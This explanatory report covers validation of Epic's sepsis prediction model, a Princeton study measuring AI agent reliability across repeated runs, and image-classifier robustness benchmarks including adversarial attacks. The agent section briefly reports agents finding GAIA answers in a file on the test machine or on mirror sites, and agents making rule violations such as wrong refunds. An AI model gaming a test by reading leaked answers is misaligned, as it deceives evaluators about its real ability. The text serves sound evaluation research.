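Epic's range of 0.76 to 0.83 falls between the first two rows. The third row is the most relevant to doctors, because a warning about a patient already under treatment helps them little. In that row, the model did no better than chance. In 85% of sepsis cases, treatment or testing for sepsis had begun before the patient met the formal criteria.

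Part of that last drop is probably because less information is available early in a stay. The researchers built a simple comparison model that ignored doctors' orders, and its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The AUC of Epic's model fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47, which suggests that the model relied partly on what doctors had already done. Epic responded in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* (Becker's Hospital Review) that organisations using the model in clinical settings had published on its benefits for patients.

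The formal criteria may also date the onset of sepsis too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read vignettes based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, the most common definition in research. A model that warns several hours before a patient meets that definition could still alert these clinicians after they would have started treatment.

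### The revised model

The second version of Epic's sepsis model uses gradient-boosted trees, a method that combines many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Hospitals can retrain it on their own past patients. Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86.

This time the outside results were similar. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient visits at four health systems that had tuned the model locally. The authors include Singh and Tarabichi, who had disagreed about the first version. To compare the sites, they found the threshold at each site at which the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

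| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Threshold | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 4% | 20% |

The new version had a higher AUC than the old one at every site; the old one's ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The new version also stayed much more accurate than the old one, with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors first ordered antibiotics, a blood lactate test or a culture.

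The 60% figure is somewhat inflated. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet, and they excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. At Michigan, this removed 30% of the sepsis cases, so the alarm would have caught about 42% of all cases. The sites were also using the alerts during the study. An alert may prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that Sepsis-3 requires, which would make the model look more accurate, although the rate of sepsis didn't change noticeably after the new version was introduced.

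Dutta and colleagues avoided that problem at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system, by running the second version for more than five months without showing anyone the scores. They checked the same predictions against three standard definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.85 under the definition for public health surveillance, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 and 0.94 under the definition for hospital quality reporting. The AUC therefore varied nearly as much across definitions as it did across hospitals in the four-site study.

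Measured accuracy can depend even more on whether it is calculated per hospital stay or per hour. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the model's second version without local tuning on 31,951 stays at Tufts Medicine, near Boston. Using the peak score from each stay, they found an AUC of 0.86 and a precision of 14.5%. When they instead evaluated the scores hour by hour, based on whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62 and precision to 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

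Tuttle and colleagues argue that the usual method is biased because the tester picks a sepsis patient's score knowing when sepsis began. The hourly method is closer to what a nurse experiences, but its results depend on the chosen time window. Dutta and colleagues got 0.84 with an eight-hour window and a locally trained model, so the low figure at Tufts may not apply elsewhere.

The 2021 Michigan result applies to a version of the model that has since been replaced, but older studies still dominate the averages. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports on a review that pooled outside tests up to August 2025 and found an AUC of 0.65 for the sepsis model. Epic replied that most of those tests covered its first-generation models, which is a fair point for the 731 hospitals it said were using the second version by then, but not for hospitals that never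 switched.

### Why precision changes between hospitals

The model had its highest AUC at MetroHealth, meaning it was better there than at the other three health systems at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without. Its precision was still lower there than at Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth.

Suppose a model catches 80% of sepsis cases and raises a false alarm for 10% of other patients, wherever it runs. Among 1,000 patients, the results are:

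| Patients with sepsis | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (10%) | 80 | 90 | 80 / 170 = 47% |
| 20 (2%) | 16 | 98 | 16 / 114 = 14% |

The model is identical in both rows, just as the spam filter was when the share of spam fell.

Odds make the effect of prevalence easier to calculate. An alert multiplies the odds of sepsis by the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, here 0.8 / 0.1 = 8. At 10% prevalence, the odds rise from 1:9 to 8:9, a probability of 47%. At 2%, they rise from 1:49 to 8:49, a probability of 14%.

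In the 2021 test, the multiplier was about 2 (33% / 17%), so an alert from the first version roughly doubled the odds that a patient had sepsis. The second version's multiplier was 5 in Oregon and 15 at MetroHealth. If sepsis had been as common at MetroHealth as in Oregon and the multiplier had stayed at 15, precision at MetroHealth would have been about 50% instead of 20%.

In practice the multiplier would change, because hospitals with more sepsis tend to have more complicated patients. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model's first version did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. In the four-site study, too, the two health systems with the most sepsis had the lowest AUCs. A hospital therefore can't work out its own precision just by adjusting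 another hospital's figure for prevalence.

### Who could have changed the result

The most likely causes of the fall in AUC from Epic's figure to 0.63 are choices Epic made. It took its labels from billing codes, timed sepsis by when doctors acted, included antibiotics among the inputs and used the same model weights at every hospital. Timing alone could account for the gap, because counting later scores raised the AUC by 0.25 in Kamran and colleagues' study. The threshold and the prevalence can't directly explain the fall, since AUC doesn't depend on either. In the second version, Epic changed the type of model and added local training at the same time, so we can't tell from its better results which change helped most.

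Hospitals chose the threshold and whether to test the model before relying on it. A threshold of 37 caught 60% of cases at Emory, but Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch the same share, so it would have missed many more patients with Emory's setting. Mass General Brigham trained the second version on about 250,000 of its own past encounters, then ran it silently before deciding whether to use it. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly install such tools without validating them locally.

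Hospitals also decide who gets the alerts and how often. Many mute further alerts for several hours after the first, which cuts the workload but can block a later, correct warning. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the hourly AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53.

Sepsis rates and the severity of patients' illness can change within weeks, and neither Epic nor the hospitals controlled them. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the first version's alerts at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, with the threshold fixed at 6. Between three weeks before the first COVID-19 cases and three weeks after, the number of patients fell by 35%, mainly because the hospitals had cancelled planned operations, but daily alerts rose by 43%. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The researchers didn't check how many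 of the extra alerts were correct. Michigan's nurses had already reported too many alerts, and the hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020.

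## Reliability of AI agents over repeated runs

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as a web browser or a booking system. It can issue a refund or delete a file before anyone checks the decision, whereas Epic's sepsis model only raises an alarm and a nurse or doctor decides what to do. People who hand work to an agent therefore need to know whether it will do the same job properly every time, which they can't learn from a single accuracy figure.

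In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran agents repeatedly on the same tasks and concluded that about two years of large gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability. The evidence for this is good where reliability means consistency from run to run, but the size of the gap between the gains in accuracy and reliability depends heavily on what the researchers included in their overall score.

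### What the researchers tested

The Princeton University team released a first version in February 2026, which covered 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and more than 500 benchmark runs. The final version covers 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026.

The Princeton team tested the agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customers who want to book, change or cancel flights, and an agent passes a task only if the airline's database ends up in the correct state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the team used the remaining 26.

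For each agent, the team did the following:

1. They ran every task five times under the same conditions. They set the model's randomness to zero where the provider allowed it, which left smaller sources of variation such as rounding and server load.
2. They reworded each task five ways without changing its meaning, adding typos and abbreviations like those of real users.
3. They made tools fail at random, for example with timeouts.
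4. They changed the format of data and tools, such as the way a database writes dates.
5. They asked the agent after each task how confident it was, from 0 to 100.
6. They had another language model, GPT-4o, search the records for broken rules and rate how serious each violation was.

The study uses the results to calculate twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better. Its online dashboard, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, lists the scores.

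| Dimension | Metric | What it measures | Range for the 15 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail | 0.55–0.87 |
| | Mix of actions | Whether runs use the same kinds of action equally often | 0.77–0.90 |
| | Order of actions | Whether runs take those actions in the same order | 0.58–0.78 |
| | Resources | Whether cost, time and the like stay stable | 0.68–0.81 |
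| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with failing tools, divided by normal accuracy | 0.81–1.00 |
| | Environment | The same ratio for changed formats | 0.82–1.00 |
| | Prompts | The same ratio for reworded tasks | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures | 0.54–0.75 |
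| | Brier score | Both of the above at once | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks without a broken rule | 0.67–0.99 |
| | Harm | How mild the violations are when they happen | 0.39–0.88 |

The overall reliability score is the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability, using only the Brier score for predictability. Safety is scored separately.

### Two agents with 70% accuracy

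Suppose two agents each complete 70% of a benchmark's tasks on average. Agent A solves the same 70% in every run and fails the rest, while Agent B has a 70% chance of solving each task in each run. Their scores on a single run would be about the same, but over five runs, Agent A would get the same result on each task every time, while Agent B would solve many tasks in some runs and fail them in others.

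| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 70% | 70% |
| Tasks solved at least once in five runs | 70% | 1 − 0.3⁵ = 99.8% |
| Tasks solved on all five runs | 70% | 0.7⁵ = 17% |

Agent B succeeds in all five independent runs of a task only 17% of the time. Researchers call the chance of at least one success in five runs (second row) pass@5, and the chance of five successes (third row) pass^5. A developer who advertises only pass@5 can make an erratic agent look nearly perfect.

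In their March 2026 comment to NIST, the Princeton University researchers argue that A's kind of failure is easier to manage. If an airline knows that its agent always fails on group bookings, it can send those to a person. It can't do that with B, which fails on different tasks each time.

That advantage depends on somebody recognising in advance which tasks A will fail, which is harder with new customer requests than with a fixed benchmark. B is also the better agent when its work is easy to check. A programmer with a good set of tests can run B until the code passes, and will nearly always succeed within five tries, while A will fail the same 30% of tasks however often it tries.

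Errors also compound across the steps of a single job. *AI agents are getting more capable, but reliability is lagging* (Kahn, 2026) describes research on three medical AI tools that pass their results along a chain. The tools were 90%, 85% and 97% accurate separately, but only 74% accurate together. This is the product of the three accuracies, as expected if errors are independent and any one of them makes the final result wrong.

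### Measuring consistency

The study's formula for outcome consistency is:

Outcome consistency = the average over all tasks of (2p̂ − 1)²

Here p̂ is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all the results are the same, 0.36 if they split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two.

Agent A scores 1. Agent B would score (2 × 0.7 − 1)² = 0.16 over very many runs, but would average about 0.33 over five, because a few runs often agree by luck. Five runs therefore make an inconsistent agent look more consistent than it is. The researchers accept this because they wanted to describe the runs they had observed rather than estimate the score over unlimited runs.

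Four readers found a mistake in this formula in the first version of the paper. The faulty formula gave zero to every task whose runs didn't all agree, so the overall score was the share of tasks with five identical results. *New Paper*, a summary of that version by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, gave a range of 30% to 75%. The corrected scores range from 0.55 to 0.87, although the models and some test software also changed.

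The corrected score is harder to understand than the old number because the same score can correspond to different shares of tasks with mixed results. A corrected score of 0.87 means that between 14% and 20% of tasks had mixed results, depending on how the runs split, and a score of 0.55 means that between 47% and 70% did.

A high consistency score doesn't necessarily mean that an agent performs well, because an agent that fails a task five times out of five gets full marks for consistency on it. The least accurate agent on the dashboard, with 16.7% accuracy, scores 0.80, while another agent with 71.1% accuracy scores 0.71. Faulty test software can also raise the score. In the first version, agents failed every GAIA task that involved an Excel file because a piece of software was missing, and these failures counted as consistent.

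Across runs, the agents were more consistent in the kinds of action they chose than in the order in which they took them. Variation in order matters to an auditor who has to check how an agent reached its result, but much less to someone using an agent to brainstorm. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs.

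### Confidence and wrong answer keys

An agent that fails now and then is much easier to use if it can warn people when it is likely to be wrong. Calibration measures whether its stated confidence is right on average. The tester sorts tasks into groups by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its success rate:

Calibration = 1 − the average gap between confidence and success rate, weighted by group size

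Suppose an agent reports 90% confidence on 60 tasks and solves 48 of them, or 80%. It reports 60% confidence on another 40 and solves 24, or 60%. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 10 points and zero. Their average, weighted by the number of tasks, is 6 points, so the calibration score is 1 − 0.06 = 0.94.

An agent that solves 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence figures don't show which answers to check. Discrimination, the AUC of those figures, measures how well they separate successes from failures. The most accurate agent on the dashboard, at 80.0%, has a discrimination score of 0.54, barely better than guessing.

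The Brier score combines the two. It is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that states 90% confidence loses 0.01 if it succeeds and 0.81 if it fails.

Calibration has improved in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models, but discrimination hasn't improved on GAIA and has worsened in some of the newest models. On τ-bench, all the agents were overconfident, and most gave confidence scores that carried no information about which tasks they had solved.

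Some apparent overconfidence comes from errors in the test. For example, an agent that reports 90% confidence on 100 tasks and solves 90 of them is perfectly calibrated. But if the answer key is wrong for 20 of the tasks and the agent solves 18 of those, the tester marks those 18 correct results as failures. Measured accuracy falls to 72% while confidence stays at 90%, so measured calibration drops from 1.00 to 0.82.

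An underconfident agent gets the opposite treatment. If it had reported 72% confidence throughout, the wrong key would have made its calibration look perfect.

A faulty answer key has little effect on consistency, because a correct result that the key marks wrong on all five runs still counts as five identical results. Its effect on robustness is also limited, because robustness is a ratio of two accuracies and the faulty key lowers both. This fits the study's finding that dropping the 24 faulty τ-bench tasks improved predictability for almost every agent but didn't reliably improve consistency or robustness.

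In the comment to NIST, they warn that such errors can distort reliability metrics more than they distort accuracy. That may be true of some metrics, but in the example above, accuracy and calibration both fall by 18 points. The agents' measured accuracy on τ-bench also rose a good deal after the faulty tasks were removed.

### How far reliability lagged behind accuracy

Kahn reports that in the first version of the study, reliability improved half as fast as accuracy on one benchmark and one-seventh as fast on the other. Those figures predate both the corrected formula and repairs to GAIA, where the researchers discovered that agents could find the answers in a file on the test machine or on websites hosting copies of the benchmark.

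The final version adds four models from 2026: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Princeton University reports that all four were noticeably more accurate than earlier models. Reliability improved slightly on τ-bench, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The newest model dates from May, so the results don't cover later releases.

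Comparing the two rates exaggerates how far reliability lags, because reliability starts much higher and has less room to improve. The dashboard's least accurate agent has 16.7% accuracy and an overall reliability of 0.69, while the most accurate has 80.0% and 0.85. The stronger agent gains 63 of the 83 points that separate the weaker one from perfect accuracy, or 76%, and 16 of the 31 points that separate it from perfect reliability, or 52%. Reliability still lags by this measure, but by far less than a factor of seven.

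The three parts of the overall score also behave very differently:

- **Robustness** has little room to rise, since 12 of the 15 agents score 0.92 or more. It therefore makes the overall trend look flatter.
- **Predictability** runs from 0.43 to 0.84 and rises closely with accuracy. Across the 15 agents, the correlation between the two is about 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect straight line.
- **Consistency** runs from 0.69 to 0.84 and has a much weaker link with accuracy. An agent with 27.6% accuracy scores 0.76, and the one with 80.0% scores 0.77.

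The second of these is awkward for the researchers, who describe their metrics as independent of raw accuracy. The Brier score isn't. If an agent always claims to be 100% confident, it loses nothing on a success and a full point on a failure, so its Brier score equals its accuracy. An overconfident agent can therefore become more "predictable" just by getting more tasks right. (Newer models are also better calibrated, so this arithmetic probably doesn't explain the whole correlation.)

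The strongest support for the study's conclusion is therefore the consistency scores by themselves. They are also what most people would mean by reliability.

Small samples add some uncertainty. With 26 tasks, an agent that gets 80% right on every run has a margin of error of about 15 points for its accuracy on similar tasks. If a single τ-bench task changes from five identical results to a three–two split, outcome consistency on that benchmark falls by nearly 4 points, so small differences between agents on τ-bench may be due to one or two tasks.

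Rabanser and colleagues give three reasons they could be wrong. Their choice of metrics was partly subjective, although they settled the list before running the experiments. Accuracy might become so high that reliability stops mattering. And although reliability is improving more slowly than accuracy, it may still be improving quickly in absolute terms, since a linear trend would bring agents to 100% reliability in three years. They doubt the trend will stay linear, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

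### How much a clean record proves

The researchers think an agent doing high-stakes work without supervision would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before reliability stopped being a separate concern. Five runs per task are far too few to show that an agent is that accurate.

Suppose an agent fails each run with probability p, independently of the other runs. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

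(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 / n

After n independent runs with no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% (exact; the approximation is poor here) |
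| 100 | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

An agent that succeeds five times out of five could still fail nearly half the time. Demonstrating a 99.9% success rate would take about 3,000 runs without a failure, and demonstrating 99.999% would take about 300,000.

The runs also have to be independent and resemble the work the agent will do. Five clean runs of each of the 26 τ-bench tasks would give 130 runs and an upper bound of 2.3%. But as with repeated answers to the science questions, if the agent behaves the same way each time it repeats a task, the effective sample size is only 26, and the bound is 11%.

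Aviation has a far stricter target of at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this by testing alone would take three billion flight hours without such a failure, or 34 years for a fleet of 10,000 aircraft flying day and night. Because test flights can't prove that a system meets the target, aircraft makers must also follow rules for designing and checking it, and these rules are stricter for systems whose failure could do more harm.

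### Whether robustness and safety belong in reliability

The definition of reliability that NIST adopted in 2023 is performing without failure under given conditions. Only one of the study's four dimensions, consistency, fits that definition well. Robustness concerns changed conditions, and NIST lists safety as a separate characteristic. A critic could fairly say that the researchers measured four different properties and called the combination reliability.

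Their defence comes from safety-critical engineering, where they found the same four concerns in several industries:

- **Consistency.** Aviation standards require flight-critical software to behave deterministically, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. Safety systems in nuclear plants have to respond reproducibly within tight time limits.
- **Robustness.** Aviation equipment goes through tests with extreme temperatures, vibration and lightning.
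- **Predictability.** Nuclear engineers model thousands of ways a reactor could fail and estimate the probability of each. Many safety systems switch to a limited but safe mode when uncertainty is too high.
- **Safety.** Aviation authorities class failures from minor to catastrophic and allow the worst ones the lowest probability. Nuclear risk assessments estimate radiation doses, health effects and costs as well as how often accidents happen.

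Rabanser and colleagues did not use the classical definition of reliability, which is the probability of operating without failure for a set period under set conditions. They explain that this definition requires a clear idea of failure, a known pattern of demands and fixed operating conditions, all of which agents lack. For instance, an agent can reach the right outcome by an unsafe route, and its users can ask for almost anything.

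"Dependability" would be a closer match for the full set of properties, since the 2004 taxonomy of dependable computing treats both reliability and safety as attributes of dependability. The researchers rejected the word because it also covers availability and ease of maintenance, which depend on the servers rather than the agent's behaviour. They add that "reliability" is the term safety-critical standards use. This second reason is only partly convincing, since two of the main standards they cite, for industrial control and for cars, have "functional safety" in their titles.

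Reviewers for the conference raised a related point, and the team considered changing the paper's title to make clear that the paper was about measuring reliability rather than defining it. They kept the title because others had already cited the paper under it. In the final version, they call their four dimensions a working operationalization, a practical way to start measuring reliability, and say that formal definitions should develop alongside it.

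Counting robustness as part of reliability makes the agents look more reliable overall and narrows the differences between them. Without it, the average of consistency and predictability would range from 0.58 to 0.83 across the 15 agents, instead of 0.69 to 0.87.

The near-perfect robustness scores for faulty tools may partly reflect retries by the test software. The software makes 20% of tool calls fail, but in the paper's code outline it then retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. If the experiments followed this outline, only 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1% of calls failed permanently. Rewording the task was a harder test, and on GAIA it caused pronounced drops for several models.

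Leaving safety out of the average was sensible, because the safety score can hide how severe a violation was. The score is 1 minus the share of tasks with a violation multiplied by the average severity, where each violation's severity is rated 0.25, 0.5 or 1. One catastrophic violation in 100 tasks gives a score of 0.99, and so do four trivial ones, although the catastrophic violation would be much worse for an airline. On τ-bench, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds.

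The paper describes most violations as low or moderate in severity. But on the dashboard, ten of the 15 agents have a harm score of 0.50 or less, so their average violating task is of medium severity or worse. GPT-4o produced all these ratings, and the researchers acknowledge that using a language model as the judge has its own reliability problems.

### Replies to the study

A reviewer of the first version on PREreview, a site where researchers comment on preprints, called the study a high-quality contribution but questioned several choices. Equal weights don't reflect users' different priorities. A bank, for example, cares more about harmful errors than about stable running costs, and the paper doesn't explain how to choose better weights. Self-reported confidence can change with the wording of the question. The reviewer also asked whether the metrics overlap, in which case the overall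 score would count some qualities twice.

The researchers reply that asking the agent for its confidence is the most practical method available to them, because ordinary customers can't see a commercial model's internal probabilities. They tell users to choose their own weights for the metrics and to leave out any that don't suit the job. Consistency, for example, is a poor measure of an agent that writes stories, because an agent that wrote the same story every time would be useless.

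An agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent, so a more basic objection is that reliability will improve on its own as agents become more accurate. Rabanser and colleagues agree that 100% accuracy would guarantee consistency, but point out that current agents are well short of it on realistic tasks. Below 100%, two agents with equal accuracy can differ in consistency as much as A and B do.

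The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science excludes agents from its guidance on automated testing, partly because their reliability raises additional methodological questions. It refers testers to the Princeton paper, among other sources.

### What developers can change

The improvement in calibration suggests that developers can make agents more reliable through training. The Princeton researchers suspect that companies have deliberately worked on calibration and safety, but can't confirm it because the training methods are secret. They see consistency and discrimination as the obvious next targets. Their more speculative ideas include an agent that tries different strategies during development and then sticks to one plan in use.

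Reliability also depends heavily on the scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools and controls what happens after an error. The PREreview reviewer considers choices such as retries, fallbacks and human checkpoints the main way people make agents more reliable in practice. The study used only one scaffold per benchmark, so its scores apply to particular combinations of model and scaffold. The same model might have a very different reliability profile with a better scaffold.

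Deployers decide how much an agent may do alone. The researchers distinguish augmentation, where a person reviews the output, from automation, where the agent's action is final. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful as a programmer's assistant but unacceptable for issuing refunds without review. The researchers suggest that deployers set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent leaves its trial phase, and that they build tests from their own tasks.

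Other causes are outside the developer's control. Customers phrase requests in their own way, websites change, and companies update their databases. Consistency also depends on the kind of task. The agents were generally more consistent on τ-bench, which has a limited set of actions, than on GAIA's open-ended questions. On GAIA's harder questions, some agents became less consistent and others more consistent, so a deployer can't assume that an agent that is reliable on easy tasks will be reliable on hard ones. The researchers recommend repeating the tests at regular intervals, because an agent can become less reliable as the systems around it change, even if nobody has altered the agent itself.

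## Robustness of image classifiers to changed pictures

The Princeton team checked whether agents still succeeded when it reworded the requests given to them. Researchers have run similar tests for longer on image classifiers, models that assign a picture to a category. Most of this work uses ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories such as "toucan" and "pelican". A classifier's ordinary accuracy is the share of 50,000 ImageNet photographs kept out of training for which its top answer matches the label.

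Three well-known tests change the photographs in different ways. ImageNet-C degrades them with effects such as blur and noise, ImageNetV2 replaces them with newly collected ones, and RobustBench searches for the tiny change that reduces the classifier's accuracy most. A classifier can do well on one test and badly on another, so calling it "robust" means little without specifying the kind of change.

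### Blur, noise and fog

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a test set made by applying 15 common corruptions to the held-back ImageNet photographs using software. The corruptions include low-light grain, motion blur, snow, fog and heavy JPEG compression. Each is applied at five severities, which gives 75 degraded versions of every photograph. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage developers from training on these corruptions, because the test is meant to measure how well a classifier handles unfamiliar ones.

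Some corruptions are harder than others. Fog, for instance, often hides more of an object than extra brightness does. To put them on a common scale, the test divides a model's errors by those of AlexNet, a classifier from 2012:

Corruption error = (model's error rates summed over the five severities) / (AlexNet's error rates summed over the same five)

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 results, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower scores are better. ResNet-50, a popular later model, scored 76.7 in the original study. It made 57% as many errors as AlexNet on brightened pictures but 89% as many on pictures blurred as if by frosted glass.

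That looks like solid progress, but most of it came from ResNet-50 being better at recognising objects in the first place. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that also covers ImageNet-C, list plain accuracy figures that make this easy to see:

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy on ImageNet-C | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.2% | 21.1% | 35.1 |
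| ResNet-50, standard training | 76.7% | 39.5% | 37.2 |
| DeiT Base, 2022 training method | 81.4% | 67.6% | 13.8 |

ResNet-50 lost slightly more accuracy to the corruptions than AlexNet did. Hendrycks and Dietterich measured this loss with a second metric, the relative mCE, and the results suggested that robustness itself had declined from AlexNet to ResNet-50.

The DeiT model tops the leaderboard, but larger models have since passed it. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a Meta model with 7 billion parameters that classifies 88.4% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly and scores 19.6 on ImageNet-C, where lower is better. The 19.6 is probably an mCE, which would mean the model is right on about 85% of the degraded pictures. If it is a plain error rate, the model is right on about 80%, which is still far above 67.6%.

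For models at this level, accuracy on ordinary pictures is a poor guide to accuracy on degraded ones. In the same comparison, Google's SigLIP 2 beats DINOv3 on ordinary pictures, with 89.1%, but makes about 50% more errors than DINOv3 on the degraded pictures in ImageNet-C, where it scores 30.0.

These models learned from enormous collections of pictures, which must include many blurred, foggy and badly compressed ones, so the corruptions are probably no longer new to them. This helps when users' photos are blurry, but it makes ImageNet-C a weaker test of how a model handles unfamiliar kinds of images.

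Researchers have responded by testing models on more types of corruption. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) tests classifiers on ImageNet-C and two later collections, one with 10 new corruptions and one with 12 that imitate how a scene's three-dimensional layout affects a picture. Croce and colleagues added the second collection to their leaderboard in 2022, partly because existing models might have overfitted to ImageNet-C. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) applies the mCE formula to models that answer questions about pictures, using 49 types of corruption.

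### New photographs of the same things

ImageNetV2 involves no damage to the pictures at all. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the procedure that had produced the original test photographs, as closely as they could:

1. They searched Flickr, the photo-sharing site that ImageNet's creators had used, for pictures uploaded at around the same time.
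2. They showed paid online workers grids of 48 candidates and asked them to select the ones that belonged to a given category.
3. They calculated each picture's selection frequency, the share of workers who had selected it.
4. They sampled ten pictures per category so that the selection frequencies matched those of the original photographs, and removed mislabelled ones by hand.

Every model did worse on the resulting 10,000 photographs, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. A straight line fits the results well:

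New accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

A model with 80% on the old pictures would get about 69% on the new ones.

Recht and colleagues considered three causes. Luck in drawing the sample could explain about one point, given 10,000 pictures. Years of tuning models on the same test photographs could have inflated the old scores, but then the newest models, which had benefited from the most tuning, should have fallen furthest. They fell slightly less, because the slope of the line is greater than 1. (The Kaggle study, also from 2019 and with some of the same researchers, found little overfitting of this kind either.) That left a difference between the two sets of pictures, and the researchers tested this by building two more sets from the same candidates:

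| How they chose the photographs | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original test | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Only pictures selected by at least 70% of workers | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten most-selected pictures in each category | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs from Flickr, yet average accuracy varies by 14 points between them. That is as wide as the range of accuracy among nearly all the neural networks that came after AlexNet. The choice of photographs therefore affected a model's score about as much as years of improvements to the models did. In a smaller experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, people were about as accurate on the new pictures as on the old ones, so the new pictures may be harder only for machines.

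DINOv3 gets 81.4% on ImageNetV2, seven points below its ordinary accuracy. The 2019 line would predict 78%, but the researchers fitted it to models with at most 83% ordinary accuracy, and the trend may not stay linear above that. *DINOv3* also reports 83.2% for an older Google model, measured with a slightly different procedure.

### The worst change within a limit

A digital picture stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as values from 0 to 255. RobustBench's main ImageNet test lets an attacker change each value by up to 4 in either direction. Engineers rescale the values to run from 0 to 1 and write this limit as ε = 4/255. Changes this small shouldn't alter what a person sees in the picture.

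Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly under every allowed change up to size ε:

Robust accuracy = (number of pictures x for which f(x + δ) is correct for every δ with |δ| ≤ ε) / (number of pictures)

Here f is the classifier, δ is the change, and |δ| is the largest change to any single value. ImageNet-C measures average performance over its list of corruptions, so one bad result among many good ones lowers the score only slightly. Robust accuracy counts a picture as a failure if even one change makes the classifier mislabel it.

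Testers cannot try every change, because a picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values and each could take nine whole-number settings. They instead search for changes that make the classifier give a wrong answer. Croce and colleagues' 2020 paper describes the leaderboard's standard search, AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in turn and tries each one only on the pictures for which the previous attacks failed. Three attacks use full knowledge of the model's internal calculations, and the fourth only observes its outputs. A picture counts as robust if all four attacks fail, even though a better attack might have succeeded, so the published figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

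The bound can be very loose. One defence had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4% on CIFAR-10, but AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%. It fell further, to 7.4%, when Croce and colleagues restarted one of AutoAttack's four attacks 30 times from different random points.

These are some of the ImageNet entries as they stood in May 2026:

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
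| ResNet-50, standard training | 76.5% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, robust training, 2020 | 64.0% | 35.0% |
| WideResNet-50-2, robust training, 2020 | 68.5% | 38.1% |
| Mixture of a standard and a robust model, 2024 | 81.5% | 58.5% |
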